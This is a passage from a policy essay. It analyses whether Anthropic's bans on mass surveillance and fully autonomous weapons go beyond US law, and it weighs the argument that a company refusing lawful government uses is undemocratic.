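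That mattered less when people had to do the combining. An agency could buy a thousand datasets, but it could not employ enough analysts to read them and write a file on every resident. A language model can do much of that work cheaply. AI analysis of lawfully bought records is therefore the largest gap between the ban and the law, because it happens after the stage that the Amendment regulates. In November, more than two dozen advocacy groups told Congress that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to compile and analyse Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*.

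A court could close part of the gap with an argument from *Carpenter*. In that case, the Supreme Court reasoned that long-term tracking used to be too expensive to do often, so people reasonably expected that nobody was tracking them. Compiling a complete file on an ordinary person's life was also too expensive to do often, so people could reasonably expect that nobody was doing that either. But the Court used the argument to decide whether police could obtain records, and a judge would have to extend it to cover records that an agency already holds.

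### Americans' messages in foreign intelligence

Congress has added to the Constitution's rules on collecting the contents of calls and emails. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires a court order before the government wiretaps someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, makes a large exception for foreigners abroad.

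Under Section 702, a special court approves the categories of intelligence and the government's procedures for up to a year at a time. The government then picks the targets without an individual court order for each, and US communications companies must hand over the targets' messages. The targets must be non-Americans whom the government believes to be outside the country. NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026) reports that Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA who supports the programme, told Congress that it had helped to disrupt terrorist attacks and trace Chinese hackers.

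When a target writes to an American, the government gets the American's messages too, which officials call incidental collection. *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (Tuccille, 2026) quotes a 2023 finding by the government's privacy board that the Section 702 programme acquires "a substantial amount" of Americans' communications this way. The law permits this, though it forbids the government to target those Americans.

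The harder legal problem arises when an official searches the collected messages for a particular American. The FBI can search by name, email address or phone number without a judge's approval. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a pseudonymous newsletter by Locke Step that favours a warrant requirement, describes a surveillance-court opinion documenting more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

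The government maintains that it needs no warrant to search messages it collected lawfully. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2019 that such a search must be judged separately from the collection under the Fourth Amendment. Locke Step adds that a trial judge in Brooklyn later found the FBI's warrantless searches for one US resident's messages unconstitutional, although she allowed prosecutors to keep the evidence. The surveillance court still approves the programme each year. The legality of these searches will remain unsettled until the Supreme Court or Congress decides.

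The New York ruling is also the best precedent for regulating AI analysis, because it held that the Constitution can restrict how the government later examines stored data. The ruling may not apply to purchased records, though, because a shopping record may never have had the constitutional protection that the contents of private messages have had since *Katz*.

### What Congress did in 2026

Congress failed to agree on a warrant rule for much of 2026. Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April. Republican defections in the House defeated five-year and 18-month extensions, and Congress kept the law in force with two short extensions, the second of 45 days (Michigan Public, 2026).

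The House passed a longer renewal of Section 702 by 235 votes to 191 on 29 April. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, it would have run until April 2029, required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans and created criminal penalties for knowing violations. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies, and Democrats refused to support even a brief extension. The law lapsed on 12 June. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* describes this as the first missed deadline in nearly two decades.

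Collection continued despite the lapse because the surveillance court had approved another year of it in March, and the statute lets an approval remain in effect until it expires. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027. Senator Chuck Grassley, who wanted a renewal, warned that companies might challenge the continued collection in court, but the Director of National Intelligence testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection.

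In November the administration asked Congress to restore Section 702, and some supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not decided whether to do so by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Section 702 permits surveillance, so the law would be stricter without it. If Congress has not renewed it when the court's approval runs out, a ban on surveillance that sweeps in Americans' messages will repeat more of the law than it does now.

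Part of the current law is secret. *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, a summary of a WIRED report, says that in March the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts pull Americans' messages from intercepted data without the legally required approvals and records. The court still approved the programme for another year. Two senators said the administration had missed its own September deadline for releasing the ruling. Without access to the ruling, a developer cannot fully check whether a limit on such filters would repeat the law.

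Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the intelligence collection that FISA does not cover, especially interception abroad. This interception can also pick up Americans' messages, since their data often crosses foreign networks. Wittes notes that the order's rules also generally restrict collection against Americans. But they are only executive rules, so a usage limit that repeats them restates something much less durable than the Fourth Amendment.

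### What does "mass surveillance" mean?

None of these authorities defines "mass surveillance". Wittes complains that civil-liberties activists use the phrase constantly although it matches no category in American surveillance law. Taken literally, it could cover a government study of disease patterns. It could also cover a dataset showing where Americans live near a place the military is thinking of bombing, even though that information might save their lives.

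He considers tying the phrase to statute. Claude could then help with surveillance that Congress has authorised, such as Section 702, but not with collection under Executive Order 12333. He rejects this because FISA is mainly about communications, so a huge DNA database of Americans overseas would not violate Section 702 even though it would be very intrusive. Another weakness became clear in June, when the programme he uses as his example of authorised collection continued after its statute had lapsed. The two sides could have argued over whether it still counted as authorised.

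Wittes prefers a narrower ban on covertly acquiring Americans' data in bulk without legal process. This ban would cover data from satellites and other sources as well as communications. It would not normally cover data that the government collects openly for purposes other than intelligence, law enforcement or defence.

His wording handles the disease study and the satellite well, and it gives an official more guidance than Anthropic's public phrase does. But it leaves out analysis, so it regulates the same stage as the Fourth Amendment, which is collection. A company that shares Amodei's concern about assembling people's records would need a separate rule.

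### Six uses compared

The table shows how the law as it stood in late 2026 applied to six things an agency might want to do. The last column shows whether Wittes's wording would also forbid each one.

| Use | Status | Main authority | Does Wittes's wording forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting domestic calls in bulk without warrants | Unlawful | Fourth Amendment, as read in *Katz*; FISA | Yes |
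| Searching Section 702 messages for an American | Unsettled | Surveillance court's yearly approvals, against the New York and Brooklyn rulings | No, because the government already holds the messages |
| Buying phone-location records | Unsettled | *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, neither of which decided the issue of purchase | Yes, if the buying is covert and in bulk |
| Scoring citizens from bought data | Lawful for much of the data; unsettled if location records go in | *Miller* and *Smith*; Privacy Act and First Amendment as limits | No, because it is analysis |
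| Matching faces at a base gate | Lawful | No reasonable expectation of privacy in plain view | Probably not, if the cameras are visible |
| Analysing public posts | Lawful, with limits on political files | *Katz*; Executive Order 12333; Privacy Act | Not the analysis; perhaps covert bulk gathering |

An agency that accepts a ban on mass interception of domestic communications gives up no power it legally has. A wiretap is a search under the Fourth Amendment, no judge could find probable cause against everyone, and Section 702 forbids targeting people inside the country.

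Scoring is the hardest to classify. If an agency bought shopping and browsing records and had a model give every resident a security score, no general federal statute would forbid it, and the third-party doctrine would make a constitutional challenge difficult. But the score's purpose matters. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement, and the First Amendment itself forbids the government to punish people for protected speech. A score that marks people down for attending protests could be unlawful even if one built from grocery purchases is not.

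The same restrictions apply to public posts. People who publish their opinions cannot expect the government not to read them, and Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies collect publicly available information. An agency can have a model summarise millions of posts about a foreign war, but its legal position is much weaker if it keeps a file on each American who opposed the war.

Face matching at a gate is lawful because visitors are in plain view, and the Court said in *Carpenter* that it was not questioning ordinary security cameras. But in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police for recording movements across the city from the air without a warrant, because the footage let them reconstruct where individuals had been. Wittes's claim that he knows of no law against filming car traffic from aeroplanes or satellites is therefore too broad. One camera at one gate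 cannot reconstruct a person's movements across a city, but a large network of cameras with face matching might.

Anthropic's ban may not cover every instance of these six uses. A search for one American whom the FBI suspects of spying is not mass surveillance, but thousands of searches without suspicion probably are. Anthropic has not published a definition that would settle whether the gate camera counts, but it does under the ordinary meaning of mass surveillance because it films everyone without individual suspicion.

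The ban therefore repeats the law on intercepting private communications in bulk and, since *Chatrie*, on most warrantless demands for phone-location data. It is not yet clear whether the ban goes further than the law on bought location records and searches of Section 702 messages. It clearly goes further where it covers face matching in public view, most analysis of public posts, and much of the profiling an agency could do with bought records.

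Most of what AI newly makes possible is in that last group, because models make it easier to read records that an agency has already obtained lawfully. Wiretapping the whole country was illegal before language models existed, and the Pentagon was not asking for permission to do it. If Anthropic's surveillance limit named only bulk interception and warrantless demands for location data, it would just repeat the law, and it would leave out the purchased records that Amodei used to explain why a limit was necessary.

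## Does a ban on fully autonomous weapons go beyond the law?

Much of Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons goes beyond the law, because no US statute forbids a weapon that chooses its own targets. People usually cite the ban as a limit of this kind, but the general rules of war still apply to these weapons, and some autonomous attacks would break those rules even without the ban.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

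The law of armed conflict consists of treaties and customary international rules. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking that a target is military. The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules most fully, but it accepts the basic principles as binding.

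None of these rules requires a human to pick each target. They bind the people who plan and order an attack, and a commander cannot pass that responsibility to software. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon needs good reason to expect that it will hit military targets where it is used. A weapon that is lawful to use over open sea could therefore be unlawful to use over a market.

A few weapons are unlawful everywhere because nobody can aim them at a specific military target. Governments check for this problem in a legal review before they adopt a new weapon. The 1977 treaty requires its members to carry out these reviews, whereas the Pentagon does so under its own policies and could shorten the procedure, but could not change the international law that its lawyers apply. It has already set a faster schedule for weapons that shoot down drones. Under a memorandum that Hegseth signed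 in September 2026, lawyers should finish those reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

### No statute or treaty on autonomous weapons

Congress has restricted only a few types of weapon. In *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a former CIA lawyer who writes the newsletter In re Arkansas cites chemical and biological weapons, which a 1991 statute bans, and mines, which Congress has sometimes limited through spending bills. He finds no such statute relevant to AI. He can imagine an argument that the Constitution requires the President or a subordinate to direct autonomous weapons, but no court has ruled on it.

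He gives an extreme example of what this leaves open. The Pentagon could station autonomous drones around the world, with orders to attack a country's leader whenever the drones determined that doing so served American interests. He thinks this would not be clearly illegal, and that it would be hard for anyone to sue before an attack. He is mainly describing what American courts would enforce, but in most circumstances such an attack would violate the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force.

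A provision listed in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The notice helps Congress follow what the Pentagon is doing, but the provision does not forbid any weapon.

The United Nations wanted a binding ban by 2026, but governments have spent more than a decade in international talks disagreeing about how to define the weapons. In September 2026 they agreed on the basic elements of a definition and planned to discuss next steps at a conference in November, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). A treaty from these talks would bind the United States only if it joined.

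### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rules written for these weapons are in a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further operator input. That includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop. Amodei uses "fully autonomous" more narrowly, for weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely.

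The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten objects that the institution that wants to use the weapon also decides what is appropriate.

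A person can exercise judgment well before a weapon fires. For example, an officer might study a stretch of sea, conclude that only enemy warships are there and launch a weapon to hunt them, with nobody approving the individual strikes. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, points out that the Defense Department's policy before 2023 did not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each engagement. The 2023 version did not add that requirement.

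The directive does require senior officials to review some weapons:

| Type of weapon | Role of the operator | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or a specific group of targets | No |
| Supervised defence of bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones, aimed only at equipment | Can stop an engagement | No |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming | None needed after activation | No |
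| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that targets people | None needed after activation | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

Three officials must agree at each review. At the review before development, one of them is the under secretary for research and engineering. Emil Michael held that post when he negotiated with Anthropic. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or request further input from an operator. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent case, but the directive's separate requirements for testing and a legal review still apply.

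Even weapons that are exempt from senior review must go through realistic tests against opponents who adapt. But the directive sets no maximum error rate, only a goal of reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

The boundary between the categories can also move during an attack. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical attack in which an officer sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the officer still selected the targets. Anthropic's limit has the same problem, since Amodei accepts partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

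Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the current version of the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) noted that it still did not forbid the military to develop or deploy autonomous weapons. A fully autonomous weapon that passes the required reviews and tests complies with the directive. Anthropic's ban forbids even that weapon, so it goes beyond Pentagon policy as well as the statutes.

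### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The Pentagon can change its directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, without asking Congress. It issued the first version in November 2012, amended it in 2017 and replaced it in January 2023.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it again. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It does not specify whether the rules on human judgment should become looser or stricter. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would limit that risk if it shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force.

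The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The 2023 text is probably still in force, though the Pentagon does not announce every change of this kind. In April, for example, it approved new targeting guidance without telling the public, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the guidance, the Pentagon expects a move towards systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

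A Pentagon official, asked about the guidance, said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. If so, current practice is stricter than the directive. But no statute or treaty requires the Pentagon to maintain this practice. OpenAI's weapons clause would not require it either, because it applies only where an existing rule requires human control.

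### Is the ban about reliability or morality?

Some people oppose fully autonomous weapons because current AI makes too many mistakes. Others think a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it becomes. Both arguments support a ban today, but only the second would still support one if AI made few enough mistakes.

Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because they are not reliable enough. Amodei wrote that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Someone who believed that machines must never make the decision to attack would be unlikely to make that offer. Wittes likewise concludes that the objection "is not a point of principle". Amodei also wrote that, without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of professional troops,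 but he presented this as another problem that guardrails might eventually solve.

Astral Codex Ten raises a concern about autonomous weapons that greater accuracy would not resolve. Soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, such as an order to shoot protesters, and the possibility of refusal restrains leaders who might give one. A robotic force that always obeyed would remove that restraint. Better technology could make this worse, because the weapons would also carry out unlawful orders more dependably. Astral Codex Ten does not favour a permanent ban, and it considers some automatic missile defences on ships clearly appropriate already. It calls for checks on autonomous forces before governments come to depend on them.

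Anthropic's argument resembles a product specification, such as the maximum load printed on a ladder. That load limit is a factual claim that a test could prove wrong. Tests could also show whether a model identifies targets accurately enough for a particular job.

But Anthropic did more than warn. The Pentagon could not use Claude in a fully autonomous weapon even if its own tests convinced it that the model was good enough, whereas a ladder's owner can ignore the printed limit and accept the risk. Amodei's reason for the ban was partly moral. He wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that puts American soldiers and civilians at risk. Those people have no say in whether the Pentagon accepts that risk. The limit therefore combines a factual claim about the model with a widely shared moral rule against supplying dangerous products.

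The factual claim would be more convincing if Anthropic had said how reliable a model would have to be. Amodei's statement gives no error rate, test or date for reconsidering the ban. If models improve and the ban stays, outsiders will have no way to tell whether reliability is still the reason for it.

### Would an unreliable weapon be illegal anyway?

If Amodei is right about current models, existing law may already forbid some of what he wants to ban. Wittes doubts that fully autonomous weapons would pass a legal review, for some of the reasons Amodei gives. A weapon that cannot tell a fighter from a shopkeeper cannot comply with the rule of distinction in a town where both are present. For that use, the ban repeats the law, even though the law does not mention AI.

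But whether the law allows a weapon's use depends on the setting, whereas Anthropic's ban applies everywhere. A model that sometimes mistakes a van for an armoured vehicle might be unlawful to use in a city but lawful in a desert that civilians have left. The law of armed conflict also does little to protect soldiers from their own army's weapons. Amodei's reliability argument covers them, as does the directive, which treats any attack on people whom commanders did not mean to target as an unintended engagement. A weapon that endangered only American troops might therefore break Pentagon policy without breaking the law of armed conflict.

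It is also hard to know how strict the reviews are. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the Pentagon as still largely unforthcoming. Outsiders can't check whether Pentagon lawyers have ever rejected a weapon because its AI was unreliable.

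If the Pentagon's lawyers approve a weapon of doubtful legality, an "all lawful uses" clause gives the supplier little basis for objecting. *In re Arkansas* argues that a customer does not breach such a clause by doing something only arguably illegal. A ban that names the type of weapon avoids the dispute over legality. So even where Anthropic's ban repeats the law, it could stop a weapon that the lawyers had wrongly cleared.

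### Does the ban stop anything the military does?

In March, Wittes suspected that the weapons dispute was largely or entirely hypothetical. The military did not use fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was willing to help research them, so the limit might apply to a "null-set" of real cases. Just Security wrote in the summer that there were no known reports of the United States deploying offensive weapons of this kind, although the Pentagon had not directly ruled it out.

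The military has automatic defences, such as those on ships, that can fire without a person approving each shot. Wittes's claim is therefore safest if limited to offensive weapons. Nobody has reported that the automatic defences run on Claude, so they do not undermine his point about the dispute.

The government replies that a company could disrupt future operations. In a June memorandum, Trump told national-security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. The worry is reasonable because a weapon takes years to develop, and engineers who design one around a model need to know they will still be allowed to use the model when the weapon is ready.

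The Pentagon's plans have made the limit less hypothetical since Wittes wrote. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want the command ready to begin operations by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army wants autonomous artillery and missile systems ("autonomous fires") by fiscal year 2028. These plans need not involve fully autonomous weapons, since the Pentagon also calls supervised weapons autonomous.

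A drone whose operator decides whether to strike may be technically close to a fully autonomous one. Just Security describes the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, as able to complete a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to strike. The military could make such a drone fully autonomous largely by changing how it operates the drone, although the directive would require senior approval first.

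The government's reply is more persuasive against refusals trained into a model than against contractual bans. Anthropic could not shut down a model that the Pentagon was running, so its contractual ban gave it no power to disable a weapon during a battle. Planners who know about a fixed ban beforehand can choose another supplier. A trained refusal is a bigger operational risk, because testers might miss it and soldiers might discover it in combat.

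### Missile defence against incoming drones

Suppose fifty drones attack a military base at once, too many for its staff to approve each shot. The law of armed conflict allows the base to use a system that shoots them down automatically, because an attacking drone is a military target. The directive exempts this system from senior review if an operator can intervene and the system fires only at equipment.

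Commanders must still consider the risk to civilians. Wittes notes that falling debris from intercepted weapons regularly kills people, and a system could also mistake a passenger aircraft or a friendly military aircraft for a threat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft.

Wittes asks whether Anthropic would object to Claude in a system like this. Anthropic's court complaint described its limit as a ban on lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight", so the ban probably doesn't cover a supervised defence. If the base switched to a mode in which nobody could intervene, the ban would seem to apply. That mode could still be lawful, particularly on a ship far from civilian traffic, in which case the ban would go beyond the law.

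Reliability is also a weaker reason for a ban here, because a human who takes too long may let the drones through. Anthropic could avoid the problem by exempting defences against uncrewed weapons if tests showed the model was better than the alternatives.

### An AI that picks human targets in a city

Suppose a drone patrols a contested district and fires at anyone its model classifies as an enemy fighter. The model would have to distinguish fighters from civilians who carry guns for protection. It would also have to detect when a fighter has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, because the law protects the fighter from then on.

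Proportionality is harder, because it requires someone to weigh civilian harm against a military advantage that depends on the wider plan of battle. A commander could make part of that judgment in advance, perhaps by confining the drone to one building that troops had watched for days. But people in a city move around, so the judgment could be out of date within minutes.

If current models can't do this reliably, a commander who sent the drone would break the law, and Anthropic's ban would only repeat existing law. The directive would also require senior review, because its exemptions for autonomous weapons don't cover attacks on people. If a future model made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, using the drone might become lawful, because no clear rule requires a human to make the decision to kill. A company that kept the ban would then be going beyond the law and would have to rely on the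 moral argument.

Keeping a human involved does not make an attack lawful either. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India, citing an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and that its AI then chose the specific target, apparently propane tanks. If the station had no military use, the operators' decision to direct the drone there was unlawful, and more accurate software would not have made it lawful.

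### A remote model that steers a drone

OpenAI has argued that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud. But the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on where the model runs. The directive defines an operator as a person, so a model that steers a drone from a data centre is not an operator. If the model also chooses what to attack, the drone is an autonomous weapon under the directive. Anthropic's ban would apply to it if no human was involved. If a person chooses the target and the model only flies the drone there, the weapon is semi-autonomous and Anthropic permits it.

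An enemy can jam the connection between a drone and a remote AI model. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones that carried their software on board, so they could keep flying and identify targets after losing contact with their pilots. A drone that relied on a remote model would have to break off the attack when it lost contact, or switch to simpler software that might be worse at recognising civilians.

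The directive does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it is less clear whether it applies to a model that directs many weapons but is not part of any of them. Just Security notes that Scale AI, an American defence contractor, promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step operations, and that the directive does not make clear how to classify these systems.

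For example, an officer might have ten seconds to approve a list of targets that a remote model proposed for a hundred drones. Each drone could count as semi-autonomous because a person formally selected its target. It is unclear from Anthropic's public wording whether such a brief approval keeps a human in the loop. But the law of armed conflict requires feasible precautions, so an officer who had time to check the targets and approved the list without reading it could break the law, even though a human authorised every strike.

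## Is it undemocratic for a company to refuse a lawful government use?

Both limits in the Anthropic dispute bar some things that the law allows, so the democratic-legitimacy objection reaches both of them. The objection rests on three premises:

1. Decisions about using force and watching people belong to bodies that voters can hold to account.
2. The law records what those bodies have decided, so if the law permits a use, they have chosen to allow it.
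3. A company that bars a lawful use changes that choice, although voters cannot hold the company to account.

If all three premises are true, a company acts undemocratically whenever it bars a lawful use, even if its reasons are sensible. People who make the objection usually take the second premise for granted, although it is the easiest to doubt.

### Who makes the objection

In the post that ordered agencies to stop using Claude, President Trump wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF", according to Common Dreams. In a statement the same day, reposted as *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the President and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces,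 "not unelected tech executives".

Michael combined this objection with a different one. In Lazarus (2026), *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*, he promises that the Pentagon will obey the law but refuses to give way to any "profit-driven tech firm". He also says a company can't sell AI to the Department of War and then not "let it do Department of War things". That second objection is about what a customer may expect from a purchase, so a private customer could make it too. In January, Semafor reported a similar view from the military, that it should have the final say over Claude as it does over any other technology it buys. Military suppliers attach conditions to their products, such as who may repair them, but they rarely restrict what an operation may aim at.

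Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, is the best-known advocate outside government of the view that such a refusal is undemocratic. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that people who want defence companies to go "beyond the law" want a "corporatocracy". In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks what should determine the allowed uses, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. He objects that Amodei is "not elected and not accountable to the public".

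When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on *60 Minutes* in November 2025 who had elected him and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one", according to Fortune (2025). He added that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making decisions about AI.

### Which accountable body?

So hardly anyone in the dispute rejects the first premise. They disagree about which body is accountable. Trump named the commander-in-chief, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, fund the military and make rules for it. The technology writer Gruber (2026), who reads Thompson's essay as a case against corporatocracy, also noticed that Congress was absent from the affair.

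Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) reports that Democratic senators and at least one Republican urged the Pentagon to withdraw its ultimatum. In a letter of 27 February, Senator Markey's office (2026) told Hegseth that decisions to use deadly force "must remain in human hands". These objections gave Anthropic no authority, because Congress acts by passing laws. But they make it hard for the Pentagon to claim that it speaks for all elected officials.

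Officials in the same administration had also accepted the limits. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, said in an interview published by the Hoover Institution that the Department expanded its contract with Anthropic in summer 2025 and kept the restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He told Persuasion that Michael later found the terms too onerous, though earlier political appointees had not. An administration may change its mind, and voters may want it to. Still, when officials sign a contract containing a limit, they and the company have both agreed to it. The limit becomes the company's decision alone only when the government asks to drop it and the company refuses.

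Public opinion does not clearly favour the Pentagon either. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to say that AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools as to say that the military should use the tools however it wants. This result doesn't authorise a company to make rules, but it counts against Hegseth's appeal to "the American people".

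Treating current officials as the voice of democracy assumes that voters can hold them to account, which requires that voters can organise, speak and remove them. In an essay that Michigan Public quotes, Amodei worries about "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", because a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. A government could also use mass surveillance to track its opponents. A company's limit on such uses might protect the accountability that the objection depends on. But the company would then decide which lawful uses threaten democracy, and an executive with different politics might choose very different ones.

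### Is legal silence a choice?

Most of the disputed uses are lawful because nobody has forbidden them, not because Congress chose to permit them by statute. Legislators may leave a practice alone because they approve of it, because they cannot agree, or because they have never considered it, and only approval fits the second premise.

The personal blog Birchtree argues that the Pentagon's demand rested on executive power alone, because Congress has passed "zero laws" on military uses of AI. That is slightly overstated, since the defence authorisation act for 2025 included language to preserve "meaningful human control" over nuclear launches, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes. A government lawyer could use this provision against Anthropic, because it shows that Congress knows how to require human control and has not required it for other weapons. But a rule about nuclear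 launches is poor evidence that legislators considered drones that pick their own targets and decided to allow them.

Sometimes the absence of a law reflects a decision by Congress. In April 2024 the House split 212 to 212 on an amendment that would have required a warrant to search messages collected under Section 702 for Americans' communications. The amendment failed, and Congress renewed the programme without it. A company that barred warrantless searches of this kind would be refusing something Congress had debated and left in place. The same month, the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. The absence of that law shows only that the two chambers did not both pass it.

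### A guide from the steel mills

Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) helps to grade these cases. President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the power to do so. Jackson reasoned that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and at its "lowest ebb" when the President acts against Congress's will. When Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.

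Jackson's reasoning is only an analogy for usage limits, because he was deciding what a President may do, while the objection concerns what a supplier may refuse to help with. A use in the twilight zone can be lawful. But his reasoning fits the second premise well, because an executive action has more democratic backing if Congress has approved it.

Jackson's lowest category has no place in the comparison. If Congress has validly forbidden a use, the use is unlawful, and a company that bars it only repeats the law. The remaining uses differ in who has approved them:

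| Source of the permission | Nearest category in *Youngstown* | Example | What a company's ban opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express approval by Congress | Greatest power | Collecting foreigners' messages under Section 702, before it lapsed in June 2026 | A decision by the legislature |
| No rule on the subject | Zone of twilight | Using AI to build profiles from purchased shopping records | No recorded decision about that use |
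| The executive's own policy, without a statute that decides the matter | Zone of twilight | A fully autonomous weapon that passes the Pentagon's reviews | A policy that the Pentagon can rewrite |

The Pentagon's weapons policy has a little more backing than the table suggests. Congress requires the Secretary to report waivers of the policy, so it knows the policy exists and has left it in place. Jackson thought inaction by Congress could sometimes invite a President to act. But tolerating a policy is weaker evidence of approval than voting for it, particularly when the policy leaves "appropriate" human judgment undefined.

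One programme can involve several kinds of choice. The Republic reports that Michael said the military needed AI for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield, because the United States might have only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. Congress voted roughly $25 billion for the project in 2025, so a developer that refused all work on it would be opposing something Congress had chosen to build. But funding the shield did not settle whether a person must approve each interception, so a developer's ban on fully autonomous firing would leave Congress's choice largely intact.

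### Has the law failed to catch up?

Amodei defends the surveillance limit by arguing that the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. Congress never had to decide whether agencies should keep a detailed file on every resident, because doing so used to cost too much.

Thompson accepts much of this. He calls AI a "friction solvent" and says that many supposed safeguards worked only because they were difficult to get around. His solution is new legislation and stronger oversight. He thinks that cheering for an unelected executive to make the decision leads towards a more despotic future.

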